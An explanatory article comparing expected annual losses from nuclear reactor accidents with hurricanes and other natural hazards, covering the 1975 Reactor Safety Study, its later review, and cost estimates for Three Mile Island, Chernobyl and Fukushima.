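# Expected damage from nuclear accidents compared with hurricanes and other natural disasters: what the loss records show

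## What is being compared, and what does "expected damage" mean?

Expected damage is the average loss a hazard causes per year, counting both quiet years and disastrous ones. Insurers and governments calculate it for hurricanes, earthquakes and floods. Engineers and economists have tried to do the same for nuclear power plants, where the danger is an accident that melts the reactor's fuel and spreads radioactive material over the surrounding area. The loss record for serious reactor accidents is short compared with the long record for hurricanes, and it is dominated by Three Mile Island in the United States (1979), Chernobyl in the Soviet Union (1986) and Fukushima Daiichi in Japan (2011).

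An insurer needs to know the average loss to set a premium, and also how large a single claim could get. A nuclear regulator has to decide how much more safety to demand from plant owners. Voters, ministers and utilities choosing between energy sources want the price of nuclear electricity to include the cost of accidents. Sornette, Maillart and Kröger (2018) note in *Exploring the limits of safety analysis in complex technological systems* that insurers and politicians sometimes rely on engineers' accident probabilities, although the engineers mostly want them for finding weak points in a plant.

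Comparing nuclear accidents with natural hazards helps show whether the risk from nuclear accidents is large or small. The first official comparison, the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Reactor Safety Study* (1975), set reactor accidents beside dangers that Americans already lived with, and was meant to inform decisions about how far to rely on nuclear power. Such a comparison can't show whether nuclear power is a better buy than coal or gas, because that would require the accident and pollution costs of those fuels.

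### Expected annual loss

Risk combines the likelihood of an event with its consequences. Expected annual loss puts the two into one number: take every loss that a year might bring, multiply each by its probability, and add up the results. If the possible losses are L₁, L₂ and so on, with probabilities p₁, p₂ and so on, then

expected annual loss = p₁L₁ + p₂L₂ + …

Suppose hazard A causes $1 billion in damage every year, while hazard B has a 1% chance each year of causing $100 billion in damage and otherwise causes none. Both have an expected annual damage of $1 billion, which is 1 × $1 billion for A and 0.01 × $100 billion for B.

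Suppose an analyst has 30 years of records. For A, one year would have been enough. For B, the chance that all 30 years pass without an event is 0.99 to the power 30, or about 74%, and the recorded average is then zero. If the record includes one event (a 22% chance), the average is $3.3 billion a year, and if it includes two or more (4%), the average is at least $6.7 billion. No 30-year record of B can therefore give the correct figure of $1 billion a year. The method is unbiased, because the estimates average exactly $1 billion over all the 30-year histories that might have happened, but an analyst has only one of those histories. Waiting for more data helps slowly, since the chance of an empty record drops to 5% only after about 300 years.

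Hazards A and B have the same average annual loss, but their losses differ in size and frequency. An exceedance curve shows this difference by giving, for each size of loss, the yearly frequency of a loss at least that large. Hazard A's curve stays at once a year for every loss up to $1 billion and then drops to zero, while Hazard B's stays at once in a hundred years up to $100 billion before it drops. Each curve encloses a rectangle with an area of $1 billion a year, which is the hazard's expected annual loss. Expected annual loss equals the area under the exceedance curve for any hazard, and the United Nations Office for Disaster Risk Reduction (UNDRR) calculates its national loss averages this way, as UNDRR's *Methodology* explains. Real curves slope downwards from frequent small losses to rare disasters, and where the slope is gentle enough (a "heavy tail"), the rare disasters account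 for most of the expected loss.

The return period is the average time between losses of at least a given size, or one divided by their yearly frequency. Hazard B's $100 billion loss has a return period of 100 years. People often misread the term, and UNISDR's *Global Assessment Report on Disaster Risk Reduction 2015* (2015) warns that a 500-year loss does not happen every 500 years, and that having one today does not make another less likely tomorrow. A 100-year loss has a 1% chance of happening in any one year. Over a century, the chance of at least one is 63%, so more than a third of centuries would have none.

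### Reactor-years and core damage

Nuclear accident risk is usually measured per reactor-year, which is one reactor operating for one year, so 100 reactors accumulate 100 reactor-years every calendar year. In 1975 the NRC put the chance of a core melt at about one in 20,000 per reactor per year. For the 100 American reactors it expected by about 1980, the same estimate meant a one in 200 chance per year of a core melt at any of them. The second figure is 100 times higher because it covers all 100 reactors.

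Core damage means overheating that damages or melts a reactor's fuel, whether or not radioactivity escapes the site. It can happen even after the reactor has shut down. Stopping the nuclear chain reaction cuts the heat to a few percent of its operating level, but radioactive fragments in the fuel keep decaying, and the heat they produce fades slowly. If pumps and water fail to remove this heat, the fuel can reach its melting point, which the 1975 study gives as about 5,000°F (2,800°C). Radioactive gases and particles then leave the fuel, and only the containment, a nearly airtight building around the reactor, can hold them in. Core damage frequency, the number engineers quote most often, measures how likely core damage is, but not whether the containment would hold. According to the NRC's glossary entry *Core damage frequency*, it also depends on how a reactor is designed and run, so one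 plant's figure may not apply to another.

### Three accidents

At about four in the morning on 28 March 1979, pumps at Three Mile Island, near Middletown, Pennsylvania, stopped sending water to the steam generators that draw heat from the reactor. The reactor shut itself down as designed. Pressure rose, and a relief valve opened to lower it but then stuck open, while the control room instruments indicated that it had closed. According to the NRC's *Backgrounder on the Three Mile Island Accident*, the staff had no gauge for the water level over the core and inferred it from the level in another tank, which was misleadingly high. So they cut back the emergency cooling water while coolant was pouring out through the valve. According to an older NRC account, about half the core melted. But very little radioactivity escaped, and the two million people in the area received on average about a sixth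 of the dose of a chest X-ray.

The Chernobyl accident happened on 26 April 1986, during a safety test of whether the plant's own equipment could keep the cooling going between a loss of station power and the start of the diesel generators. The staff ran the test at low power on a reactor with two dangerous features, described in IAEA's *The Chernobyl Accident* (1992), a report by advisers to the International Atomic Energy Agency. In the state the reactor had reached, more steam in the core sped up the chain reaction, which made more steam. The control rods also had graphite sections at their lower ends, so inserting a rod from its highest position at first increased the reaction at the bottom of the core. Engineers had noticed this effect at a sister plant in Lithuania in 1983, and the chief designer had promised changes but never made them. As the turbine slowed during the test, the pumps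 it powered slowed too, and steam built up. The emergency insertion of the rods may then have been decisive. The power surge blew the reactor apart. The reactor had no containment able to withstand such a rupture, and the graphite in its core caught fire. Radioactive material escaped for ten days and rose to about a kilometre, and shifting winds spread it over much of Europe (OECD Nuclear Energy Agency, 2022). The authorities closed off the land within 30 kilometres and, according to NRC's *Backgrounder on Chernobyl Nuclear Power Plant Accident*, moved about 115,000 people out in 1986 and another 220,000 later.

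The Fukushima Daiichi accident began with a natural disaster, so a comparison has to separate the losses caused by each. On 11 March 2011 a magnitude 9.0 earthquake cut the power lines to the plant, and the tsunami that followed wrecked most of its backup supply. The three running reactors shut down correctly but then lost their cooling. Their fuel melted, all three containments failed, and hydrogen from the reactors exploded inside three of the plant's buildings. Radioactive material fell on land and sea, and the authorities evacuated more than 100,000 people. IAEA's *The Fukushima Daiichi Accident* also records that the earthquake and tsunami themselves killed more than 15,000 people and devastated a long stretch of coast. The flooded towns belong with the natural disasters and the evacuated district around the plant with the nuclear accidents, but where both hit the same place, the division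 is partly a matter of judgement.

### Why hurricanes leave a better record

A hurricane does damage in three ways. Wind strips roofs and throws debris. The storm surge, seawater that the wind piles up against the coast, floods low ground, most severely at high tide. Rain swells rivers, sometimes days later and far inland. All three damage property that people can put a price on, and adjusters and officials can usually inspect it within days or weeks.

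A nuclear accident does almost no physical damage outside the plant. The loss there comes from moving people out, cleaning soil and buildings, throwing away food, and giving up the use of land and intact houses, possibly for decades. Its size therefore depends partly on what the authorities later decide is safe. Even the damage inside the plant can take years to establish. At Three Mile Island, people first entered the reactor building in July 1980, sixteen months after the accident, and workers didn't lift the lid off the reactor vessel until July 1984.

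The record also contains fewer nuclear accidents than hurricanes. When the NRC made its comparison in 1975, four hurricanes in the previous ten years had each caused between $0.5 billion and $5 billion of damage, in the dollars of the time. Its reactors had about 200 reactor-years of operation and no core melts, so it had to rely on estimates for them. The worldwide nuclear record is now much longer, at roughly 10,000 to 15,000 reactor-years according to Sornette and colleagues, but they count only three to five core damage events in it, fewer than the number of hurricanes in a busy decade. The count depends on whether Fukushima's three reactors are treated as one event or three.

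The advantage is limited, because natural hazards have their own version of hazard B. Before 2011, Japanese scientists did not consider a magnitude 9.0 earthquake off Fukushima credible, and the plant's designers had relied mainly on historical records, which covered too short a time. Disaster analysts therefore also use models for the largest events. UNISDR's *Global Assessment Report on Disaster Risk Reduction 2013* (2013) presents "hybrid" exceedance curves for ten Latin American countries, which combine recorded losses from frequent, small events with modelled losses from rare, large ones, since neither source covers the whole range. Much of the curve for hurricanes comes from observation, while the part that matters most for reactors rests on a few data points.

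### Which costs more: three different questions

People who argue over whether nuclear accidents or hurricanes "cost more" are often answering different questions.

One question is how much each hazard costs a country, or the world, in total in an average year. The answer depends on how much of each hazard there is. A country with two reactors and a thousand kilometres of hurricane-prone coast could run its reactors badly and still expect to lose more to storms.

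Expected damage can also be measured per unit of exposure. Suppose that hazard B is a fleet of 100 reactors, each with a 1 in 10,000 chance per year of a $100 billion accident. The expected loss is $10 million per reactor-year, or $1 billion a year for the fleet. Adding 300 identical reactors raises the fleet's expected loss to $4 billion a year and shortens the return period of an accident from 100 years to 25, but the loss per reactor-year is still $10 million. A utility considering one more reactor needs the figure per reactor-year, while a finance minister needs the fleet total. In 1975 the NRC cautioned against extending such multiplication far into the future, because later reactors would probably be safer, as later cars and aircraft had been. For hurricanes the obvious unit is the value of property in the storms' path, which can't be converted into reactor-years. Someone choosing an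 energy source would sensibly compare losses per kilowatt-hour of electricity, a unit that doesn't apply to hurricanes.

The remaining question is how large the worst single event is. B's is a hundred times larger than A's, although their average losses are equal. An insurer with $20 billion in reserve could cover A indefinitely out of premiums, but the first loss from B would bankrupt it. Insurers therefore look at the probable maximum loss, which UNDRR defines as the loss that has a given small probability of being exceeded in a year. The result can depend heavily on the probability chosen. Hazard B's probable maximum loss is zero at a return period of 50 years (a 2% annual probability) but $100 billion at 200 years (0.5%).

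## What did the first official comparison claim in 1975, and what became of it?

The *Reactor Safety Study*, which the NRC published in October 1975, put the expected damage from 100 American reactors at about $2 million a year, compared with $500 million a year for hurricanes. The study based the hurricane figure on recorded losses but calculated the reactor figure from a model of accidents that had never happened. Reviewers criticised the model in 1978, and in January 1979 the NRC said it no longer regarded the study's estimate of overall reactor risk as reliable.

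The Atomic Energy Commission (AEC), which then both promoted and regulated nuclear power, started the study in 1972, partly to replace one that Brookhaven National Laboratory had done for Congress in 1957. That earlier study estimated that a worst-case accident could kill 3,400 people and cause $7 billion of property damage, figures that opponents of nuclear power often cited, but nobody could calculate how likely such an accident was. *The origins of The Reactor Safety Study* (Wellock, 2021) describes two attempts in the 1960s to estimate the probability. One allowed for as many as one major accident in 500 years of reactor operation. The other put the odds between one in 100 million and one in 10 quadrillion, a result the AEC's staff considered useless.

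Norman Rasmussen, a professor of nuclear engineering at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, directed the new study, which took about 60 people three years. James Ramey, an AEC commissioner, had a comparison with everyday risks added to the plan. According to Wellock, Ramey was a passionate supporter of nuclear power and was attracted by the study's publicity value. The NRC took over the work when it replaced the AEC as regulator in January 1975.

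### How the team estimated accident probabilities

Rasmussen's team had no core melts to count, so it split each possible accident into smaller failures, many of which had happened often enough to provide data, and combined their probabilities. Engineers call this method probabilistic safety assessment. It relies on diagrams called event trees and fault trees.

An event tree starts with a fault, such as a broken cooling pipe, and follows what could happen next. At each safety system it splits into two branches, one where the system works and one where it fails. Suppose a large pipe breaks once in 10,000 reactor-years, and the emergency cooling fails in one out of 100 such breaks. The core then melts in this way once in a million reactor-years (1/10,000 × 1/100). Adding up the probabilities of all the paths that end in a melted core gives the total core melt probability, and further branches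 cover whether the containment holds.

Analysts get numbers such as the one in 100 from a fault tree, which starts with the failure of a system and works backwards to possible causes, including stuck valves, power cuts and operators' mistakes. They multiply the probabilities of two failures if both are needed to cause the next one, and add them if either is enough, which is nearly exact when both probabilities are small. A typical tree in the study had about 300 basic causes, which could disable the system in roughly 30,000 combinations. Human error was often a bigger problem than faulty hardware. In some circumstances the team gave an operator a one in 100 chance of failing to open a manual valve, compared with one in 10,000 for a fault that left the valve shut.

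Multiplying probabilities works only if the failures are independent. Two pumps that each fail once in 100 attempts should both fail once in 10,000. But if they share a power supply that fails once in 1,000 attempts, an analyst who overlooks it will underestimate the risk by a factor of about ten. The team searched carefully for these common-cause failures but acknowledged that it could not be certain of finding every significant one.

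The team analysed one pressurised water reactor and one boiling water reactor, the two types in commercial use in the United States. It estimated the probability of a core melt at about 6 in 100,000 per reactor-year for the first and 3 in 100,000 for the second, and rounded the average to one in 20,000. The result was a surprise because, according to Wellock, the AEC had approved the full study believing it would confirm the usual guess of one in a million.

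### From radioactive releases to dollars

A core melt can cause almost no damage outside the plant or a great deal, depending on how much radioactivity escapes, where the wind takes it and how many people live there. The team therefore built a computer model of the consequences and ran it on 140,000 combinations of release, weather and population, using census data and weather records from reactor sites.

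The model added up five costs: evacuating people, housing them while they could not return, cleaning up, writing off property that was too contaminated to clean, and destroying up to a season's crops. Written-off property was the largest cost. The model included $17,000 for each person who had to move permanently, to cover land, buildings and the move.

The amount of property the model counted as lost depended on how much radiation the team considered acceptable. The team set the limit in towns at 25 rem (a unit of radiation dose) over 30 years. According to the NRC, doubling the limit would have cut the affected area to a quarter, and lowering it to 10 rem would have made the area two and a half times larger. A government's choice of safety standard could therefore change the cost of the same accident by a factor of several.

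The results form an exceedance curve for a single reactor. The study's damage tables don't specify a price year, so the amounts are best read as dollars of the early to mid-1970s.

| Chance per reactor-year | Damage outside the plant |
|---|---|
| 1 in 20,000 (any core melt) | most likely under $1 million |
| 1 in 100,000 | $150 million or more |
| 1 in 1 million | about $1 billion or more |
| 1 in 10 million | $3 billion or more |
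| 1 in 100 million | $8 billion or more |
| 1 in 1 billion | about $14 billion, the largest predicted |

Joining the points with straight lines gives an expected annual loss (the area under the curve) of about $10,000 per reactor, or $1 million for 100 reactors. The study's own figure is $2 million. The $150 million in the second row may explain some of the difference. According to the main report, 80% of core melts would cost less than $300 million, which suggests that the figure in that row should be higher.

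Only about 3% of the area lies beyond $3 billion. The worst accidents therefore contribute very little to expected damage in the study's model, because their probability falls much faster than their cost rises. Most of the expected damage comes from accidents costing less than $1 billion.

### How the team counted hurricanes

For hurricanes, the team used a Department of Commerce list of 51 storms that struck the United States between 1900 and 1972. To estimate how often a storm killed at least a given number of people, it counted the storms that did and divided by 73 years. Five killed more than 400 people, a frequency of about 7% a year, and 32 killed at least 11, or 44% a year. The deadliest storm destroyed much of Galveston, Texas, in 1900 and killed 6,000 people. One such storm in 73 years is a frequency of 1.4% a year, but the team thought the frequency had since fallen because forecasts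 and communications had improved.

For damage, the team used only the storms of 1952 to 1972, because the coast had far more property on it in 1972 than in 1900 and the full 73-year record would have been misleading. The executive summary places four storms of $0.5 billion to $5 billion within the previous ten years, but the table in the main report dates one of them to 1955. The costliest was Hurricane Agnes in 1972, at $3.5 billion, and the team gave a storm of that size a return period of 20 to 100 years.

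Hurricane damage averaged $500 million a year over the 21-year period, or about $10.5 billion in total. Agnes alone accounts for a third of that. If the team had stopped counting in 1971, the average would have been about $350 million a year.

The study's list of annual losses also includes car accidents at $5 billion, fires in buildings and other property at $2.2 billion, and tornadoes at $50 million. The 100 reactors come last, at $2 million. The NRC concluded that reactor accidents would have a negligible effect on the country's total economic losses.

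The study also claimed that nuclear plants were about 1,000 times less likely than other sources to cause equally costly accidents. It put the chance of a $1 billion nuclear accident at one in a million per reactor-year, or one in 10,000 per year for 100 reactors. Hurricanes had done damage on about that scale four times in 21 years, or roughly one year in five, which makes them about 2,000 times as likely. The study expected a $1 billion earthquake about once in 50 years, which is 200 times as likely. The factor of 1,000 is a fair summary of the study's figures, so its accuracy depends on whether those figures were right.

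### Was the comparison fair?

The biggest weakness was that the team could use observed losses for hurricanes but had to model them for reactors. Observed losses have errors too, and these are larger for the largest storms because there are so few of them, but an analyst can at least estimate the errors from the number of storms. A model can also be wrong because the modelers overlooked a way for the accident to happen, and no statistical formula measures that kind of error.

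The contrast was weaker for other natural hazards. Recorded earthquake damage in California was low because most of the big earthquakes had struck when the state had fewer people and buildings. The team therefore raised its earthquake curve to match a government estimate of the damage such earthquakes would cause in the 1970s, including $3 billion to $5 billion from one in Los Angeles. The meteorite curve was entirely theoretical.

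The team estimated that its reactor accident probabilities could be too high or too low by a factor of five, and that the true damage could be between a fifth and twice what it predicted. If both figures were too low by the full margin, expected reactor damage would rise tenfold to $20 million a year, still a twenty-fifth of the hurricane figure. The study would have to have underestimated reactor damage by a factor of 250 for the two hazards to be equal. Quite large errors could therefore change the size of the gap substantially and still leave hurricanes with the higher expected damage.

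The damage figures also left out the plant itself and the cost of replacing its electricity. These omissions have the largest effect on the figures for the most common accidents. The study's estimate that a core melt would most likely cost less than $1 million excludes the large power station that the accident would ruin. Three Mile Island was an accident of this kind, and the study's method would have recorded almost no property damage from it.

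The study's charts showed other accidents as about 10,000 times more likely than nuclear plants to kill large numbers of people, but they counted only people who died soon after the accident. According to a footnote, the charts left out delayed deaths because nobody had comparable figures for other hazards. The omission makes little difference for most of those hazards, but it removes most of the harm from reactor accidents. For an accident with a one in a million chance per reactor-year, the study predicted less than one early death, followed by about 170 cancer deaths a year, mostly between 10 and 40 years later. Over 30 years that comes to about 5,000 deaths, none of which appeared in the charts. The damage estimate also excluded the cost of illness and death.

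Some of the team's simplifications made reactors look worse. For instance, the model left out changes in wind direction, and the team thought including them would have reduced the area contaminated above the limit. Most of the first 100 reactors would also be newer and probably safer than the two the team had analysed.

### The 1978 review and the 1979 withdrawal

Congressman Morris Udall, who chaired the House committee on interior affairs, wrote to the NRC with misgivings about the study, particularly its executive summary. In 1977 the NRC set up a review group under Harold Lewis, a professor at the University of California, Santa Barbara. Its seven members included past critics and past defenders of the study.

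Lewis, Budnitz and colleagues (1978), in *Risk Assessment Review Group Report to the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission*, could not tell whether the 1975 study's estimate of the core melt probability was too high or too low. They were certain the study had understated its margin of error, but could not say by how much. They blamed limited data, poor statistics and the difficulty of quantifying common-cause failures. They were also unconvinced that fires, earthquakes and accidents started by human error added as little to the risk as the study claimed.

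Other faults tended to overstate the risk. Where the team was unsure, it had often chosen cautious values, as regulators tend to do. It had also ignored operators' ability to improvise in an emergency, as staff had done during a fire at the Browns Ferry plant in Alabama in 1975. Lewis and colleagues saw no way to tell whether the cautious assumptions outweighed the optimistic ones.

They were harsher about the executive summary, which politicians and the public read far more widely than the rest of the study. They thought it played down both the consequences of accidents and the uncertainty of the probabilities. But they considered event trees and fault trees sound, and recommended that the NRC use them more. One member, the physicist Frank von Hippel, doubted that the method could ever give high confidence that core melts were much rarer than the limit set by experience.

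The NRC's chairman sent the agency's response to Congress on 18 January 1979, ten weeks before the Three Mile Island accident (Hendrie, 1979). The NRC withdrew any past endorsement of the executive summary and said it did not regard the study's estimate of the overall risk of reactor accidents as reliable. It also accepted that outside experts had not reviewed the study properly before publication.

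The NRC still allowed its staff to use individual parts of the study where the data were good enough, for example to compare two designs, and it supported wider use of the method in regulation. It did not say that reactors were more dangerous than the study had claimed. Staff could keep comparing nuclear power with other hazards if they stated how uncertain the nuclear figures were. The instructions Hendrie enclosed also told them to point out how hard it is to be confident in probabilities far too low for experience to confirm, and the comparison with hurricanes depended on such probabilities.

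### The defence of the study

The Electric Power Research Institute (EPRI), the American electricity industry's research body, thought the study had probably overstated the danger of reactors. The consultants Science Applications, Inc. argued in *Comparison of the EPRI and Lewis Committee Review* that the study's average result was most likely 12 times too high, and at worst too low by a factor of less than four. If the same factors applied to the damage figure, the $2 million a year would most likely fall to about $170,000, and at worst rise to less than $8 million.

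Science Applications had helped to analyse data and event trees for the original study, so it was not a neutral judge. Even so, it agreed with Lewis's group on most points, including the margin of error, which it considered 13 times too small. They disagreed mainly about whether anyone could tell if the study's estimates were too high or too low.

Rasmussen's team found that small leaks, operators' mistakes and routine disturbances that force a reactor to shut down contributed more to the risk than the dramatic failures regulators had traditionally concentrated on, such as the sudden break of a large pipe. In 1978 Lewis and colleagues complained that neither the NRC's research nor its regulation gave enough weight to this finding. The accident at Three Mile Island in March 1979 supported it, because the accident involved a routine shutdown, a small leak and a mistake by the operators.

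Wellock credits the study with identifying the weaknesses behind the accident, and says that this restored its reputation. The study deserves that credit for its ranking of causes, but one accident can't confirm its estimated probability of one in 20,000. An accident that cost little outside the plant is also weak evidence of how much a severe one would cost.

In 1981 Brookhaven repeated the comparison for the NRC in *A Risk Comparison* (Coppola and Hall, 1981). Coppola and Hall used solid lines for recorded hazards and dashed lines for predicted ones. They had no new model of reactor accidents and reused the 1975 curves, warning that critics considered the error margins too small. Unlike the 1975 comparison, theirs included delayed cancer deaths, but they added only one year's worth to the early deaths. Because the cancers would be spread over about 30 years, a delayed death counted for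 roughly a thirtieth of an immediate one.

Their work also shows how much the choice of data can change a curve. They drew the hurricane curve twice, once from the storms of 1900 to 1977 and once from 1938 to 1977. The longer record includes the Galveston hurricane and extends to 6,000 deaths, while the shorter one has no storm that killed more than 750. Better warnings may justify using the shorter record for deaths, but they noted in the same report that hurricane damage had risen dramatically as people built along the coast.

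Models could also overestimate risk. One model of railway accidents involving chlorine, a poisonous gas, predicted far more deaths than the one death recorded in 50 years, and the modelers had to redo the calculation to allow for people escaping.

Coppola and Hall compared only deaths. They left out property damage because most estimates for hurricanes and floods were too rough, often reliable only to the nearest factor of ten. Their report therefore did not replace the 1975 figures of $2 million and $500 million.

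## How much have nuclear accidents cost?

Three Mile Island cost between $3 billion and $11 billion in 2013 dollars, nearly all of it inside the plant. In December 2023, the Japanese government put the total for Fukushima at ¥23.4 trillion, or about $165 billion at the exchange rate then. Published estimates for Chernobyl range from $32 billion to several hundred billion dollars. Analysts disagree mostly because they count different things, but the Fukushima total is also uncertain because the hardest part of the clean-up has barely begun.

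The on-site costs of a reactor accident are the ruined plant, its cleanup, and the more expensive electricity that replaces its output. The off-site costs include evacuation, compensation, decontamination of land and buildings, destroyed food, and illness.

### Three Mile Island and the cost of losing a plant

The Three Mile Island accident destroyed a reactor that had cost about $700 million to build and had been in commercial operation for only three months. The clean-up lasted until 1993 and cost about $1 billion. Together, the reactor and clean-up cost very roughly $4 billion in 2013 dollars, not counting the electricity the owner had to buy from elsewhere. According to the NRC, insurers paid about $71 million in claims and legal costs outside the plant, or about 4% of the cost of the reactor and clean-up before adjusting for inflation. The radiation doses were too small to add a measurable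 cost for illness.

*Economic Risks of Nuclear Power Reactor Accidents* (Burke, Aldrich and Rasmussen, 1984) estimated how losses would usually divide between the plant and its surroundings. The study came from Sandia National Laboratories, a US government research centre. Its third author, Norman Rasmussen, had directed the 1975 *Reactor Safety Study*. Unlike the 1975 model, the 1984 model included the loss of the plant itself and the costs of its decontamination and repair, replacement electricity, illness and medical care.

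Burke and his co-authors sorted events by severity. The mildest were forced outages, which are unplanned shutdowns that leave the core undamaged. More serious accidents, like Three Mile Island, damage the core but release little radioactivity. In the worst accidents, fuel melts through the reactor vessel or a large release contaminates the surroundings. No American commercial plant had experienced one of these. Forced outages were common enough to count, at about ten per reactor-year between 1974 and 1980. For core melts, the team had to take the probabilities and radioactive releases from the 1975 study.

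Burke and colleagues applied the model to Surry 2, a reactor in Virginia. Over the rest of the plant's life, severe accidents were expected to cost less than $6 million, compared with $100 million to $300 million for forced outages. (Both are present values in early-1980s dollars, so later losses count for less.) Even for core melts, most of the expected loss was on-site. Only very unlikely accidents with large releases would cost as much outside the plant as inside it. They concluded that spending on preventing core melts would probably do more good than spending on limiting the damage outside, because prevention also saves the plant.

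These results used the 1975 probabilities, which the NRC no longer considered reliable. Even with a large error, forced outages could still rank above severe accidents, because the expected cost of accidents would have to be about 17 times too low to match even the bottom of the range for outages. The split between on-site and off-site losses is less certain because it depends on how often a core melt leads to a large release, as it did in the next two major accidents, Chernobyl and Fukushima. Chernobyl's reactor had no American counterpart, but Fukushima's were boiling water reactors of American design.

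### Fukushima's growing bill

The first official estimate of Fukushima's cost was about $50 billion, according to the BBC's *Japan Fukushima nuclear plant 'clean-up costs double'*. The government has since announced three larger estimates, which the table gives in trillions of yen, unadjusted for inflation. The first two columns draw on Enerdata's *Fukushima disaster related-costs soar to US$188bn (Japan)*, and the last adds the increases The Japan Times (2023) reported.

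| Cost (¥ trillion) | 2013 | 2016 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compensation to people and businesses | 5.4 | 7.9 | 9.2 |
| Decontamination and interim storage of soil | 3.6 | 5.6 | 6.2 |
| Decommissioning the reactors | 2.0 | 8.0 | 8.0 |
| Total | 11.0 | 21.5 | 23.4 |

Decommissioning accounts for more than half of the jump in 2016. A trade ministry official said the new figure relied on certain assumptions and on the cost of Three Mile Island, according to Toyo Keizai's *Japan Doubles Fukushima Disaster-Related Cost to $188 Billion*. Three Mile Island is a weak guide because it had one damaged reactor and the fuel stayed inside the vessel, while at Fukushima the fuel melted through in three reactors. The minister, Hiroshige Seko, said he did not expect the total to rise further but that it might, and it did rise seven years later.

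Too little of the work has been done to test the ¥8 trillion figure. The plant's owner, Tokyo Electric Power (TEPCO), began a trial removal of melted fuel in September 2024, after three postponements, and had taken two samples by April 2025. In November 2026 Japan's Board of Audit, which checks the government's accounts, put the cost of decommissioning at no less than ¥5.8 trillion. It also warned that the job could cost considerably more than planned (Ziegler 2026, *Japans Rechnungshof warnt vor steigenden Kosten für die Stilllegung von Fukushima*).

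Court rulings and foreign import restrictions were still adding to the cost of compensation more than a decade after the accident. In December 2022, after courts ruled in favour of evacuees, a government panel widened the guidelines on payments for mental suffering. TEPCO expected this to add about ¥385 billion for 1.48 million people. In August 2023 it started releasing treated water from the plant into the sea, and some countries restricted Japanese seafood. By March 2026 the company had paid another ¥90 billion to businesses that lost sales. These details come from the Japanese newspaper 日本時事新聞's account of the audit, *東電の賠償に充てた国の資金、回収は最短2050年度 株価が今のままなら15年延びる 検査院* (2026).

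Past spending is more certain than any forecast. Japan's Board of Audit counted ¥8.6 trillion spent on the Fukushima accident by the end of 2017 and ¥12.1 trillion by 2022. The Asahi Shimbun's *12.1 trillion yen spent so far on Fukushima nuclear disaster* (2022) divides the second figure into ¥7.1 trillion for people affected by the accident, ¥3.0 trillion for decontamination, ¥0.3 trillion for temporary storage, and ¥1.7 trillion for decommissioning and contaminated water. Decommissioning is the least certain item, and most of its cost is still to come. It made up 14% of the spending but about a third of the official estimate.

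By March 2026 TEPCO had paid ¥11.7 trillion in compensation, which here includes decontamination and storage, and it expected the total to reach ¥13.8 trillion. That estimate had risen in each of six revisions since August 2021, when it was ¥12.3 trillion, and the auditors expect more increases. The government's figure of ¥23.4 trillion already allows for some increase, because the ¥15.4 trillion it includes for compensation is the limit on the bonds that finance the payments, not a forecast. TEPCO's estimate plus ¥8 trillion for decommissioning would give ¥21.8 trillion.

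None of these totals includes interest. The government borrows the money and recovers it over decades from electricity companies and, it hopes, from selling its TEPCO shares. The auditors calculated that recovery would end in 2050 if all went to plan, and in 2065 if the share price and TEPCO's special payments stayed at their recent levels. Interest was close to zero for years and totalled only ¥51 billion by March 2026. At that month's average rate, interest on the ¥7.9 trillion debt would be ¥102 billion a year, or roughly ¥1.2 trillion in total if the debt fell steadily to zero by 2050. An economist might reasonably exclude interest from the damage because it is the cost of paying later, but taxpayers still have to pay it.

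Exchange rates can hide such changes when the bill is converted to dollars. The ministry's 2016 estimate was worth $188 billion when it was announced. The 2023 estimate was 9% higher in yen but worth about $23 billion less, because the yen had fallen.

### Why one institute arrived at a much higher figure

The Japan Center for Economic Research, a private institute in Tokyo, estimated in 2019 that the Fukushima accident would cost between ¥35 trillion and ¥81 trillion. The highest figure included about ¥40 trillion for treating the contaminated water stored at the plant. The total fell to ¥41 trillion if Japan instead diluted the water and released it into the sea, which it has since chosen to do. The lowest figure assumed that Japan would also leave the reactors sealed in place rather than dismantle them.

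The ¥41 trillion is therefore the figure to compare with the government's ¥23.4 trillion. Decontamination accounts for nearly ¥14 trillion of the ¥18 trillion difference. The institute allowed about ¥20 trillion for it, including the final disposal of the soil and other waste. The government's ¥6.2 trillion covers decontamination and interim storage, but the soil can't stay there permanently. The institute may have assumed too expensive a method of disposal, but final disposal will cost something, so the official total probably understates the whole loss.

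The official categories also leave out the value of the ruined reactors and of the electricity they would have produced. People disagree about whether to add the cost of shutting down Japan's other reactors after the accident.

### Chernobyl

The Soviet Union had no market prices for most of what it lost at Chernobyl. It broke up five years later, and its successor states went through severe inflation and unstable exchange rates. Any dollar total therefore depends heavily on how the analyst converts the losses.

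The best-known estimate of Chernobyl's cost comes from Belarus, which received much of the contamination although the plant was in Ukraine. Belarus put its losses over 30 years at $235 billion, according to *Chernobyl's Legacy* (2005), a report by the Chernobyl Forum, a group of United Nations bodies and the governments of Belarus, Russia and Ukraine. Ukrainian estimates over a similar period are about $180–200 billion.

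National estimates of this kind combine three sorts of cost:

- direct damage, such as property that people had to abandon
- spending on resettlement, health care, benefits, monitoring and work at the reactor
- lost production from farmland, forests and factories that went out of use, along with dearer energy

Estimating lost production means guessing what the land and factories would have earned without the accident. Many Soviet factories and farms lost much of their value in the 1990s anyway, so assuming they would have kept producing as before would overstate the loss. Belarus spent about $13 billion on Chernobyl between 1991 and 2003, according to the same report. That is about 6% of the $235 billion estimate, though it excludes the expensive first five years and the losses of households and farms, which don't appear in a government's budget.

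The Belarusian and Ukrainian estimates add up to more than $400 billion, excluding losses in Russia and the rest of Europe. Both governments were seeking foreign aid and had little reason to choose low figures. Their estimates are good evidence that Chernobyl cost far more than Three Mile Island, but they don't establish whether it cost more than Fukushima.

### The accident databases

An average cost has to include the smaller accidents too. Benjamin Sovacool, an energy policy researcher, compiled a list of nuclear accidents that grew from 99 events to 102. He then worked with Spencer Wheatley and Didier Sornette, two risk researchers at ETH Zurich, on a larger list, which had 174 events in 2015 and 216 in 2016.

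*Of Disasters and Dragon Kings*, a preprint (a paper released before journal publication) by Wheatley, Sovacool and Sornette (2015), lists unintentional events at nuclear energy facilities that killed at least one person or caused at least $50,000 of property damage. "Facility" covers the whole supply chain, including uranium mines, fuel factories and transport. The researchers searched for sentences that contained both a term such as "nuclear power" and a word such as "meltdown" or "leak", and required a published source for each event. These sources ranged from academic papers to press releases, companies' filings with regulators, and newspaper articles in English.

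The cost of each event includes destroyed property, emergency response, environmental clean-up, evacuation, lost production, fines, and court and insurance claims, all in 2013 dollars. It also includes $6 million for each death, the low end of the values that US agencies use when they weigh the cost of a safety rule against the lives it would save. Loss figures for natural disasters don't usually include a value for deaths. Including one makes relatively little difference to the largest accidents, since 1,000 deaths add $6 billion.

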